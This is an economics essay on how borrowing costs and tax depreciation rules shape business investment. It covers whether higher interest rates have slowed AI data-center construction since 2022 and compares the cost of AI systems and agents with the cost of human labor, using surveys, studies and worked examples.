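Investment often comes in large pieces. A manufacturer can't buy 7% of a production line, so it either buys the whole line or leaves its plans unchanged. A small change in loan rates therefore affects only the few firms that were close to a decision. This also helps explain why a half-point fall had about the same effect as a full-point fall, and why a fall eight times as large only about doubled the effect, since the smaller fall had already moved the firms nearest the break-even point.

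The American survey is consistent with this. If 16% of firms respond to a one-point rise and each cuts investment by a quarter, average investment across all firms falls by 4%. Sharpe and Suarez acknowledge that a responsive minority could have a sizable effect on total investment, but they did not ask firms how much investment they would cut.

German firms still seem more sensitive. They were surveyed when the European Central Bank's main rate was 4.5%, so cheaper credit would have helped them considerably, and most of them rely on loans as their main source of outside finance. The German averages also leave out firms with no plans to invest, which were much less likely to respond. Because these are averages across firms, the effect on total investment would be smaller if the biggest investors responded least.

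The German result is also closer to the low elasticity of Chirinko and colleagues than it looks, because it measures the change in yearly purchases, while their elasticity measures the change in the whole capital stock. A firm whose equipment loses 13% of its value each year has to buy 13% of its stock each year to keep the stock constant. Buying 6% more in one year and 7% more in the next therefore adds 13% of a normal year's purchases, or only 1.7% of the stock. Since a one-point fall in r lowers the user cost of such equipment by about 4.8%, the elasticity would be roughly −0.35. It would be larger in size if loans pay for only part of the equipment, and smaller if firms are just buying earlier to use the two years of cheap credit.

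Firms can respond this way without changing their hurdle rates. Most German firms would have kept theirs after the fall in loan rates, as Fukui and colleagues would expect, but more firms changed their investment than changed their hurdle rate. A cheaper loan can let a firm finance projects that already clear the hurdle but that it couldn't afford before. Consistent with this, firms that relied on outside funds or reported financial constraints were more likely to respond.

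Firms in industries with long-lived equipment also responded more strongly, as the asset-life calculation predicts, and so did firms short of skilled workers. Perhaps the short-staffed firms had more machines they wanted to buy. If so, a labor shortage and cheap credit would each strengthen the other's effect on investment, but Best and colleagues don't report what the firms would have bought.

Monthly production reports from 1999 to 2021 show that manufacturers that said they would ignore cheaper loans had also changed production less when the European Central Bank surprised financial markets, which it did many times in that period. The answers therefore identify fairly well which firms are sensitive to borrowing costs, although the reports measure production rather than investment.

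When monetary policy lowers borrowing costs by one percentage point, total corporate investment rises by about 15% in the first year, roughly twice the effect surveyed firms attributed to loan rates alone. The rest comes through channels the survey told firms to ignore, such as stronger demand. Firms' answers therefore understate how much a central bank can affect investment, even if they are accurate about the effect of loan rates. Much of the extra investment would expand production without necessarily replacing workers.

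### Why tax breaks have had larger effects

Taxes also affect the cost of capital. In 2001, the United States introduced bonus depreciation, which let firms deduct 30% of the cost of new equipment immediately. It later raised the share to 50% and, for a time, to 100%. Zwick and Mahon studied more than 120,000 firms, using difference-in-differences to compare those that buy longer-lived equipment with those that mainly buy short-lived equipment. The latter gain less from the policy because they already deduct their equipment's cost quickly. Zwick and Mahon estimate that bonus depreciation raised investment in eligible equipment by 10.4% from 2001 to 2004 and by 16.9% from 2008 to 2010.

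These effects are large for what looks like a small benefit. Zwick and Mahon give the example of a firm that buys $1 million of computers and pays tax at 35%.

| | Normal rules | With 50% bonus depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction in the first year | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Tax saved in the first year | $70,000 | $210,000 |
| Tax saved over six years | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Value today of all the tax saved, at 7% interest | $311,000 | $331,000 |

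Bonus depreciation gives the firm the same total deductions sooner, which is worth 2% of the purchase price. Under the user cost formula, this lowers the yearly cost of the computers by about 3%. A one-percentage-point fall in interest rates has about the same effect for equipment that loses a quarter of its value each year.

The bonus gives the firm an extra $140,000 in the first year, while a one-point lower rate on a $1 million loan saves it $10,000. Firms appear to care a lot about early cash. Those with taxable profits responded strongly to the bonus, but Zwick and Mahon found no clear response among firms with losses, which would have had to wait years for the benefit. Small firms responded nearly twice as much as big ones, and firms with little cash responded more than those with plenty.

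This supports the view that the upfront cost of a machine can keep a firm from buying it even when the investment would pay for itself. It also means that two policies with the same effect on the user cost can have quite different effects on the pace of investment.

The headline figures need some caution because the total effect on the economy is extrapolated from a comparison of firms that gained more with firms that gained less. If the policy had no effect on the industries that gained least, it raised total investment by only 3.9% in the first period and 6.0% in the second. Zwick and Mahon found no significant drop in investment after the temporary tax break ended, which suggests that most of the increase was new investment rather than purchases firms made early to qualify.

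### Cheaper machines and employment

If cheaper capital leads firms to automate, plants that benefited from bonus depreciation should have employed fewer people than other plants. Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* by comparing the third of plants that gained most from the policy with the rest, using confidential Census Bureau data on American factories from 1997 to 2011.

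| Outcome | Change relative to other plants |
|---|---|
| Yearly investment | +15.8% |
| Stock of capital by 2011 | +7.8% |
| Employment by 2011 | +9.5% |
| Production workers | +11.5% |
| Other workers | +8.1% |
| Average earnings | −2.7% |

Employment grew slightly more than capital, most of all among people who work with the machines. Curtis and colleagues attribute about 90% of the additional production jobs to the scale effect, which raised employment here because costs fell. Average earnings fell because the new workers were younger and less educated.

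Bonus depreciation raised investment more at plants with lower labor costs, such as those without unions. If plants had been buying machines mainly to replace workers, investment should have risen more where labor costs were higher.

Some of the employment gain at these plants may have come at the expense of plants that benefited less, in which case total employment rose by less than 9.5%. Curtis and colleagues found similar results in industry-level data, so shifts between plants in the same industry can't explain much of the gain, but shifts between industries still could.

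More importantly, the policy covered nearly all equipment. A forklift or a larger oven needs an operator, and robots account for a tiny share of factory spending. On average, equipment and employment can therefore rise together even if some machines replaced people. Employment rose more in industries that tend to adopt robots, which is evidence against heavy job losses there, but those industries also bought many other machines.

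A cut in the cost of capital can therefore speed up machine adoption without reducing the number of workers, if it mostly helps plants grow. A tax break for a technology that does whole tasks alone could affect employment differently, since firms would need to hire fewer operators as they expanded.

### Software and other intangible investment

A growing share of business investment goes to intangible assets such as software, research and brands. *Monetary policy and intangible investment* (Döttling and Ratnovski, 2020) compares how investment in intangible and physical assets responded to US monetary policy from 1991 to 2016. To separate the effect of interest rates from that of the economic boom that prompted them, the paper uses only surprise changes in policy, measured by how much interest-rate futures moved in a 30-minute window around each Federal Reserve announcement.

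After a quarter-point increase in the one-year interest rate, physical investment fell by 2.2% in national data and by 4% in company accounts, with the largest drop coming after three years. Intangible investment fell by only 0.75%.

Faster depreciation can explain only part of the difference. About two-thirds of American physical investment goes into equipment and the rest into structures. With the depreciation rates above, a one-point rise in r increases the user cost of that mix by about 6%, compared with 3% for intellectual property. Physical investment should therefore react about twice as strongly, but Döttling and Ratnovski found it reacted three to five times as strongly.

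In the journal version of their paper, Döttling and Ratnovski (2023) emphasize collateral rather than depreciation, for which they describe the evidence as "mixed". A bank can seize and sell a building if the borrower defaults, but it can do little with software written for one manufacturer. Firms therefore pay for intangible assets mostly from their own funds, and a change in credit conditions affects this investment less. The paper reports that the difference between tangible and intangible investment is greatest among firms that have trouble raising money.

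Xue and Mann found a similar difference in data on 43,000 British firms, nearly all of them unlisted. Where debt was more expensive, firms invested less in physical assets, especially if they were small or short of funds. Their intangible investment was much less sensitive to the cost of debt.

Neither team looked at purchased software separately. Xue and Mann counted only research and development. Döttling and Ratnovski's national data combine software with research and artistic works, while their company data count research plus 30% of general overheads. Much of this spending goes to salaries, and a company may be more willing to postpone a software upgrade than to dismiss researchers when interest rates rise by a quarter point. Software spending could therefore be more sensitive to interest rates than intangible investment as a whole. But software loses value quickly and makes poor collateral,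 so there is little reason to expect spending on it to respond as strongly as spending on buildings.

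## Have higher interest rates slowed the building of AI data centers?

Higher interest rates should strongly reduce spending on data center buildings but have very little effect on spending on the computer chips inside them. Since the start of 2022, American borrowing costs have risen sharply and the hyperscalers' yearly capital spending has grown almost fivefold.

### Rates and spending since 2022

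The ten-year Treasury yield is a better guide to the cost of financing a data center than the policy rate set by the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank. The policy rate governs overnight loans between banks. The Treasury yield is the return on lending to the US government for ten years, and it depends on what investors pay for government bonds. A company that sells long-term bonds pays roughly that yield plus a margin for risk. The spending figures below come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, and the 2026 figure is partly a forecast.

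| Year | Policy rate at year-end | Ten-year yield at year-end | Hyperscaler capital spending | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0–0.25% | 1.5% | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | 4.25–4.5% | 3.9% | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | 5.25–5.5% | 3.9% | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | 4.25–4.5% | 4.6% | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | 3.5–3.75% | 4.2% | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | 3.75–4% (November) | 5% (September) | $777 billion | +87% |

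Changes in the policy rate do not clearly show that builders are sensitive to interest rates. Spending stalled in 2023, when the rate peaked, and boomed in 2025 as the Fed cut it, but the boom was already under way when the Fed made its first cut in September 2024. The 2023 stall was probably also due to Amazon building fewer warehouses after the pandemic, since capital spending includes warehouses as well as data centers. In 2026 both interest rates rose, and spending grew even faster.

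The Federal Reserve (2026) announced on September 16 that its committee had voted 12–0 to raise the policy rate. The quarter-point increase was the first since July 2023 (Xinhua, *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years*, 2026). By mid-November, traders saw a 96% chance of another quarter-point increase in December (Lichtenberg, *Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers*, 2026).

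Builders' plans hardly changed between July and October 2026. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft said they would spend that year. The total was at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. After July, Meta raised the low end of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity to it.

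The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so their October plans imply at most $225 billion in the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third. That could be the start of a pause in growth, but the plans may be too low, as they were in January. Six weeks is also too short to judge the effect of September's increase in interest rates, since Chirinko and colleagues found that firms take a year or more to respond.

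Business investment outside AI has done worse. *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026), a post by the economist Menzie Chinn on the blog Econbrowser, separates AI-related investment (information equipment, software, data centers and power structures) from the rest. After adjusting for inflation, AI-related investment kept growing through the third quarter of 2026, while the rest was below its recent peak.

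Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in May 2026, gave a more positive account that October. He said that growth in investment had broadened beyond high technology (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). Both accounts can be true if investment outside high technology is recovering but is still below its peak. High interest rates may have held it back, but so may tariffs and expensive oil.

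### What builders would have spent at lower rates

Jerome Powell, Warsh's predecessor, said in October 2025 that spending on data centers was not "especially interest-sensitive". According to *Powell suggested tech giants fueling the AI boom and GDP hardly care* (Ma, 2025), his reason was that companies were building for the long run and already making money, so a quarter-point change in rates made little difference to them.

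The ten-year yield rose from 1.5% at the end of 2021 to 5% in September 2026. If the return that builders require rose by the same 3.5 points, the yearly cost of a data center that consists mostly of chips would have risen by roughly 10%. Builders would then want about 2.5% less capacity than they otherwise would at Chirinko and colleagues' elasticity of −0.25, or about 10% less at an elasticity of −1. Either effect would be too small to notice in spending that has grown almost fivefold.

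Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* found that spending by five hyperscalers had grown 70% a year since OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in early 2023. As a rough benchmark, growth at that rate from Vanguard's 2025 figure would bring spending to $707 billion in 2026, so spending is above trend. But AI models also improved greatly during the year, and spending might have been even higher if interest rates had been lower.

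As in other investment booms, strong demand can raise both interest rates and spending, even if each rate increase leads builders to drop some projects. Researchers could look for the effect of rates by studying how builders changed their plans after unexpected Fed decisions, as Döttling and Ratnovski did for business investment in general. But the AI boom is only about three years old, and there have been few such surprises in that time.

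### Why builders might ignore interest rates

AI data center construction may respond weakly to interest rates because chips lose value quickly, which makes financing a small part of their yearly cost. If this were the main reason, high rates should still discourage construction of the longer-lived buildings and power plants. But Econbrowser's AI-related total keeps growing when it includes those structures. This is a weak test, because the data on structures are annual and Chinn had to estimate the quarterly figures. Chips are also useless without a building, so a hyperscaler probably judges the two as one investment.

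Large cash flows are another possible reason higher rates haven't slowed building more. Hyperscalers long paid for most of their building from their own earnings, and Sharpe and Suarez found that many managers treat their company's own cash as free. This explanation looks weaker now than it did in 2025. *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that by September 2026, capital spending was close to 100% of operating cash flow, the money a company's business brings in before it invests. Spending sped up anyway. The full effect of higher rates may still be to come, since companies probably signed many of their 2026 contracts when they had more cash to spare.

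Builders may also expect returns so far above their borrowing costs that their projects would remain well above break-even if rates rose by one point. Statements from the companies support this explanation. In October 2025, Amazon's chief executive said the company was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could add it. Futurum's *AI Capex 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft had $80 billion of cloud orders that it couldn't fill for lack of power. Orders are better evidence than executives' optimism, although some of the biggest customers are AI companies that depend on investors' money.

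Finally, a company may build because it fears falling behind its rivals. Suppose a $10 billion data center would lose $1 billion a year, but without it the company would have a 10% chance of losing a business that earns $20 billion a year. The data center would still be worth building because it would prevent an expected loss of $2 billion a year. A one-point rise in interest rates would add only $100 million to the yearly cost.

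While demand is strong and every large company is building, it is hard to tell whether they are building for high returns or out of fear of their rivals. A fall in the rental price of chips would help show which. Companies building for the returns should soon order less, while those building out of fear should keep going until their rivals stop, so one company's cut should lead others to cut too. Meta is already a useful case because, as Futurum notes, it isn't in the same business as the cloud companies and has no comparable backlog of cloud orders to justify its plans. It still expects to spend at least $135 billion in 2026, though it may expect AI to earn that money back through advertising.

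### Paying for data centers with debt

Builders could become more sensitive to interest rates as they run out of cash. Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* argues that firms use their own cash first because it is cheap and its cost depends little on market rates. Once they have to sell bonds, their hurdle rate, the minimum return they require from a project, follows bond yields more closely. In November, Chinn wrote that AI investment should become more sensitive to interest rates, "perhaps dramatically".

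The shift to debt has been fast. The table's Bank of America and Morgan Stanley figures come from Roytburg. The Bank of England's estimate comes from Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026), and the total for the technology sector comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets*. The totals overlap, so they cannot be added together.

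| Type of borrowing | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US bonds of five hyperscalers | 2020–2024, yearly average | $28 billion |
| US bonds of five hyperscalers | 2025 | $121 billion |
| Bonds of the largest cloud companies | 2026, expected | Over $300 billion |
| Borrowing by the technology sector | January–September 2026 | About $500 billion |
| AI-related debt worldwide | 2026, forecast | Almost $570 billion |

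Goldman Sachs expects technology borrowing to reach $1.2 trillion in 2027. Even so, the extra interest from higher rates is small compared with the building budgets. A one-point rise in rates would add $3 billion a year to the cost of borrowing $300 billion, which is 0.4% of the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026.

Lenders' willingness to lend probably matters more than the interest rate. A hyperscaler that already spends all its operating cash flow has to borrow to build another data center, unless it cuts other spending, such as share buybacks. If lenders refuse, it can't build, however profitable the project looks. In its November report, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress in one area more likely to spread. *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described growing fear and exasperation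 among lenders in October.

So far, lenders have mainly charged higher interest. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) from September attribute the high extra yield on hyperscaler bonds to how many the companies were selling and how long the terms were. According to Roytburg, the financial data firm MSCI sees this as a return to normal, since investors had treated these companies as almost as safe as the government. Delays caused by financing are harder to find. Microsoft blamed late deliveries for its $5 billion cut. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) mentions both debt and project delays at the software and cloud company Oracle, but either could have caused the other.

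### Smaller builders with more debt

Higher rates are a bigger threat to companies such as CoreWeave and Nscale, which borrow heavily to buy chips and rent them out. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* reports that September's rate increase drew new attention to such borrowing just as investors were becoming more skeptical.

Suppose a small builder borrows $800 million for a $1 billion data center and expects to earn $40 million a year after interest and depreciation. If its loan rate rises by two percentage points, it pays another $16 million a year and loses 40% of its profit. A fixed-rate loan would protect it until the loan comes due, but the next data center would still cost more to finance.

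These companies control a limited share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The remaining 29% also includes Chinese companies and AI developers. If everyone outside the top five bought 20% fewer chips, total purchases would fall by about 6%, assuming their share of purchases matches their share of ownership. Hyperscalers might then buy many of those chips. Higher interest rates could therefore concentrate AI computing in fewer companies without much reducing the total.

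The failure of smaller builders could still hurt hyperscalers that rent capacity from them. Microsoft's late deliveries in 2026 show that even one of the largest builders depends partly on other companies.

### How the build-out raises interest rates

According to the September minutes, yields on two- to ten-year Treasury bonds rose by about 0.35 percentage points between the July and September meetings. Market commentators cited heavy borrowing for AI as one of several causes. Warsh agreed that "the competition for capital is real". Roytburg reports that PIMCO, a large bond investor, thinks the AI effect is overstated and mostly blames the conflict in Iran and a new view of how willing Warsh is to raise rates. Many bond investors blame the federal deficit.

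The AI boom has raised total investment less than its size would suggest. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, notes that five companies' capital spending could approach $1 trillion by 2027, compared with $5.5 trillion of total private investment. But private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of the economy since 2018, because investment in housing has shrunk as investment in data centers has grown. If housing investment recovered while the AI boom continued, competition for funds would push interest rates up further.

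Rising share prices have also made investors richer. The Minneapolis Fed economist Alisdair McKay estimates that this wealth adds 0.5% to 1% of GDP to consumer spending each year, which gives the Fed another reason to keep rates high.

The build-out also raises prices directly. Apple increased the price of its iPad Air by 25% in 2026, citing the cost of memory and storage, which data centers need too. Powell said in March that data centers were "probably pushing inflation up" (Roytburg, 2026, *Jerome Powell says you're right to blame data centers*). By the Fed's October meeting, many officials thought demand from the build-out was raising the price of consumer technology, and several saw the pressure spreading to other industries.

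The Fed's response may mostly hit other borrowers. Lichtenberg quotes Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, who described AI demand as "largely beyond the Fed's reach". Donovan said that to offset this demand, the Fed would need to create near-recessionary conditions in the parts of the economy that do respond to interest rates, such as housing and small businesses. Less home construction could even leave more electricians and steel for data centers.

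Borrowing by hyperscalers could slow AI's spread among smaller firms. If bank loans help these firms use AI, as Ferrando and colleagues' results suggest, such borrowing could make it slightly harder for a small manufacturer to pay for the software and training it needs to use AI.

### Power, grid connections and chips

Physical shortages may also explain why builders have responded weakly to interest rates. Suppose companies want to build 100 data centers, but the power grid can connect only 60. If higher rates make 20 of the projects unprofitable, 80 remain, and companies still build 60. Higher rates would slow construction only if they left fewer than 60 profitable projects. Lower rates would lengthen the queue for grid connections without speeding up construction.

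There is good evidence that data-center projects are waiting for power. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie found in March 2026 that data-center development was slowing because the grid couldn't keep up with demand, according to Roytburg. Only a third of planned projects were under active development. That share probably exaggerates the shortage, since developers can announce projects they never seriously expect to build. But Microsoft's unfilled orders suggest that power was limiting sales to real customers. Power plants and grid upgrades can take years to build, so extra money does little to relieve the shortage quickly.

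Chips and memory are scarce too, which makes spending a misleading measure of construction. If equipment prices rose by 10% in 2026, the 87% increase in hyperscaler spending would buy only 70% more equipment. Some of the spending growth that appears to show builders ignoring interest rates may just reflect higher prices charged by suppliers.

Local opposition is another constraint. Lichtenberg cites a count of 44 places where voters approved data center restrictions in the November 2026 elections. The incoming governors of Texas and Georgia have talked about pausing new projects. Such restrictions could stop data centers that would be built at any plausible interest rate.

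Delays also make financing more expensive. If a company finishes a $1 billion building but waits a year for power, it loses $80 million at an 8% required return. If the building also contains $1 billion of chips that lose a quarter of their value each year, the wait costs another $330 million, of which $250 million is the chips' lost value. Companies therefore have more reason to worry about the date of their grid connection than about a one-point change in rates.

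In late 2026, power and equipment therefore seem to limit hyperscalers more than the cost of borrowing does. That could change quickly if lenders lost confidence, because a company can lose access to credit in weeks.

### How a slowdown would reach AI users

A slowdown in construction would affect users gradually because existing data centers would keep running. Their owners have already paid for the chips, so they gain by running them as long as rental income exceeds the cost of power and staff. If a slowdown cut the growth of computing capacity from 100% to 80% a year, capacity would be 10% lower after one year than it would have been otherwise, and 19% lower after two.

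If demand stayed strong, providers would raise prices, limit how much each customer could use or make customers wait. Nebius already raised its rental prices in October 2026, and Microsoft's customers were waiting for capacity early in the year. Providers could also devote less capacity to training new models, which would leave more for current users but delay improvements.

Most firms would probably keep using AI if it cost more. The median company in Baslandze and colleagues' survey planned to spend $35,000 on it in 2026, so even a 20% increase in all of its AI costs would add only $7,000. The effect would be larger for firms that run AI agents around the clock or build AI into products with thin profit margins. Surveys that count adopters could therefore miss a slowdown that had a large effect on how much work AI does.

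A slowdown caused by weak demand would affect users differently. If builders overestimated demand and some went bankrupt, their creditors could sell the chips cheaply to new owners, who would still want to rent them out. Construction would fall, but AI could become cheaper for a few years, until those chips wore out or became obsolete.

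## When is AI cheaper than the labor it would replace?

Running an AI model often costs a small fraction of a worker's wage. Several years ago this was already true of computer vision, the branch of AI that recognizes what an image shows, yet most firms would have lost money by replacing workers with it. *Beyond AI Exposure*, a 2024 paper by Svanberg, Li and colleagues, estimated that American firms could profitably automate only 23% of the work that computer vision could do, measured by wages. The figure is out of date because it assumes that each firm builds its own system, but the calculation shows which costs can outweigh a low running cost.

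### The bakery

Svanberg and colleagues searched a government database of job tasks for work that computer vision could do, such as reading X-rays or inspecting products, and found 414 such tasks in American businesses. People familiar with each job told them how often workers make mistakes at it, which set the accuracy a machine would need. The researchers then estimated what it would cost to build, train and run a system that accurate for five years, and compared that with five years of pay for the same work.

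Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each. Checking ingredients makes up about 6% of a baker's work, so a camera that spots spoiled food could save about $14,400 a year. A full production system cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, before any spending on data or computing. They also priced a bare-bones version, with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, at $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain.

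At a 5% discount rate, even the bare-bones system costs about $723,000 over five years, while the labor it would replace costs about $65,000. A bakery would need about 55 bakers to break even on that system and about 220 to break even on the full one. If bakers' pay rose by 10%, those numbers would drop to about 50 and 200.

Running the system was a tiny part of the cost. Svanberg and colleagues cautiously assumed it would need an hour of chip time for every hour of a worker's time. At 2023 cloud prices, an hour of chip time cost about $0.40, compared with about $24 for an hour of a baker's time.

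The size of the firm mattered far more to whether automation was profitable than the price of computing. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. The share worth automating would rise from 23% to 88% if a single supplier served the whole country, but only to 49% if every firm could build a bare-bones system for each task.

General-purpose models have since removed much of the cost of building an AI system. A bakery can now send a photo to a model that millions of other customers also pay for. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that such models would often be enough. They gave the example of a manufacturer that wanted to identify its parts from customers' photos of broken ones. An outside model is unlikely to have learned that firm's catalog. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings paper by some of the same researchers, argues that the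 need for such customization will hold back automation. If data and staff get cheaper more slowly than computing, they become the bottleneck.

### Why full automation costs so much more than partial

The 23% estimate is based on the assumption that firms automate a task either completely or not at all. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) studied the same tasks in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, but let each firm choose how much of a task to automate.

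They began by training image-recognition models with different amounts of data and computing. Every extra unit helped less than the one before. They then converted accuracy into working time with a measure of uncertainty. A biologist who must identify an animal from 500 possible species starts out very uncertain. An AI system can narrow the choice to a few species, and the biologist settles the rest. Li and colleagues assume that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person has to resolve, so the share of labor saved is

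(U₀ − U₁) / (U₀ − U₂)

where U₀ is the uncertainty at the start, U₁ is what remains after the AI has done its part, and U₂ is the small amount that employers already accept from human workers. If a task starts with six units of uncertainty, the AI reduces it to two and employers accept one, then the AI has done four-fifths of the work.

For a simple yes-or-no task, a small system saved 80% of the labor and a larger one saved 91%. The larger one used four times as much data and a model 20 times as big, trained for five times as many steps, which takes roughly 100 times the computing. For a task with 500 possible answers, the same increase in scale raised the saving from 35% to 75%.

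A hypothetical example shows why a firm might stop short of full automation. The firm spends $100,000 a year inspecting products and can choose among three systems.

| System | Labor it replaces | Yearly cost of the system | Labor that remains | Total for one firm | Total per firm if 20 firms share the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Basic | 80% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $21,000 |
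| Better | 91% | $35,000 | $9,000 | $44,000 | $10,750 |
| Near-perfect | 100% | $90,000 | $0 | $90,000 | $4,500 |

A firm on its own should buy the basic system and keep some of its inspectors. If 20 firms share the cost, the near-perfect system is cheapest for all of them. Higher wages also favor a more accurate system. A 10% raise would not change the single firm's choice, but doubling wages would make the better system cheapest, at $53,000 compared with $60,000 for the basic one.

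Li and colleagues estimate that if each American firm built its own systems, 10.8% of the pay for vision work would be worth automating, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small. If all the firms in an industry shared a service, the share worth automating would be 96.7%. With one service for the whole economy, it would be 99.6%, including 95.8 points from full automation.

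The paper concludes that people and AI will keep sharing tasks in the long run because full automation is often too expensive. Its figures support this conclusion for firms that build their own systems, but they support the opposite one for a service shared among firms. Most firms rent AI today, so the shared case is closer to current practice. But it is an upper limit, since it assumes that one system suits every firm that does the task and that finding and persuading customers costs nothing.

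Even if an industry shared AI services, people would still do part of some tasks. Airport security screeners mostly sort what they see into fewer than ten categories. Li and colleagues estimate that machines could profitably take over 24% of screeners' working time, nearly all of it through full automation. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on visual tasks with more than 250 possible answers. Partial automation would be worthwhile for less than half of that time, and full automation for none of it.

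The single-firm result is less than half of the earlier 23%, even though it allows for partial automation and uses many of the same cost figures. The difference probably comes from new estimates of how complex each task is and how much training it needs. A gap that large shows how rough such cost models are, and both results probably understate what a small firm can do with a general-purpose AI model in late 2026.

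### What firms spent when they dropped freelancers

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a business payments company that employs Stevens. The records cover thousands of firms from 2021 to 2025 and include their payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, and online freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr.

Between the end of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of spending going to these marketplaces fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share going to the two AI companies rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that had paid for freelancers in the spring of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

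These totals don't show that AI replaced the freelancers, so Stevens compared firms by how much they had relied on freelancers before ChatGPT's release. The firms that had relied on freelancers most should have had the most to gain from AI, and they made the largest cuts in freelance spending and the largest increases in AI spending. For each $1 less they spent on freelancers, they spent $0.03 more on AI, compared with $0.30 in the next group.

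If these ratios measure the cost of the same work, freelancers would have to cut their rates by 97% to compete with AI at the first group of firms and by 70% at the second. A 10% change in freelancers' rates would still leave AI cheaper for both groups.

There are several reasons to think that the $0.03 is too low:

- The heaviest users of freelancers were already spending less on them before ChatGPT appeared. Some had probably just finished an unusually large project, so their spending would have dropped anyway.
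- The records don't show the cost of engineers or computing infrastructure that a firm needed to put AI to work. Nor do they show the time of employees who now write the prompts and check the results.
- Stevens counted payments only to OpenAI and Anthropic. A firm that bought AI from Google or Microsoft would appear to have replaced its freelancers for free.
- Stevens's separate estimates are that the heaviest users' AI spending rose by 0.8% of their total spending and their freelance spending fell by 15%. That works out at about $0.05 per dollar.

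The $0.30 estimate is less certain because it was statistically significant only in the last quarter of the data. Stevens thinks the true figure lies between the two estimates.

Even a correct ratio for freelancers might not apply to employees. A firm buys a translation or a logo from a freelancer as a separate job with its own price, and it can stop buying at any time. An employee's work is harder to divide this way. If AI does a third of an accountant's work, the firm saves nothing on pay until it reduces the accountant's hours, gives the accountant other useful work or manages with fewer accountants.

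### What a finished task costs

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million tokens that it read and $30 per million that it wrote. An earlier lightweight model cost $0.20 and $1.25. A job that involves reading a million tokens and writing 50,000 costs $6.50 with the stronger model and about $0.26 with the lighter one. At $25 an hour, roughly the labor cost in the earlier examples, $6.50 pays for about 16 minutes of work.

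But tokens are only part of the cost of finished work. For an agent that serves bank customers, McKinsey estimates that tokens make up 20% to 25% of the costs that vary with use, and that paying people to oversee the agent makes up another 70% to 75%. McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10% to 20% of the agent's account-opening cases.

The table compares McKinsey's cost estimates for signing up bank customers with the amount of labor the same money would buy. The middle two rows cover a single conversational agent. The other rows cover the whole process of opening an account, which involves five to seven agents and two to four teams of people when done with AI.

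| Work | Cost per customer | Labor at $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process before agents | $50–150 | 2–6 hours |
| One agent, 2,500 customers a year | $4–6 | 10–14 minutes |
| One agent, 5,000 customers a year | $3–4 | 7–10 minutes |
| Whole process with agents and human oversight | $10–30 | 24–72 minutes |

On these figures, AI cuts the cost of opening an account by about 80%, a smaller saving than comparing token prices with wages would suggest. The figures for the whole process are illustrative, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.

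A bank with few customers would save less. Much of the agent's cost is fixed, so doubling the number of customers raised the total only from $10,000–15,000 to $15,000–20,000. In some banks, a team of agents can cost $100,000 to $200,000 to run, presumably per year. That is as much as two to four workers at $50,000 each, so a small bank might not have enough work to justify it. Renting AI has made the bakery's problem smaller, but a firm still needs enough work to spread the fixed costs over.

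### Why AI bills can rise while prices fall

McKinsey reports that companies' AI spending is rising sharply even as tokens get cheaper. This is partly because firms use AI for more tasks and because agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. Agents' costs can also grow faster than the length of the task.

Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its record of the job at each step and rereads the whole record before the next one. In a ten-step job it reads 110,000 tokens, which cost $0.55 at $5 per million. In a 100-step job it reads 10.1 million tokens, which cost about $50. If a worker paid $25 an hour takes 12 minutes to do the short job and two hours to do the long one, the labor costs $5 and $50. The agent then costs about a ninth as much as the worker on the short job and about the same on the long one.

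Agents are also more likely to fail at long jobs. If this agent finishes only half of its long jobs, each success costs about $100, and somebody must also spend time finding the failures. Providers charge less for text that a model has already processed, so long jobs are cheaper in practice than in this example.

AI becomes cheaper than labor more slowly than improvements in its capabilities suggest. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, coincided with higher spending on running the models. When an agent first completes a week-long project, running it may cost more than any employer would pay.

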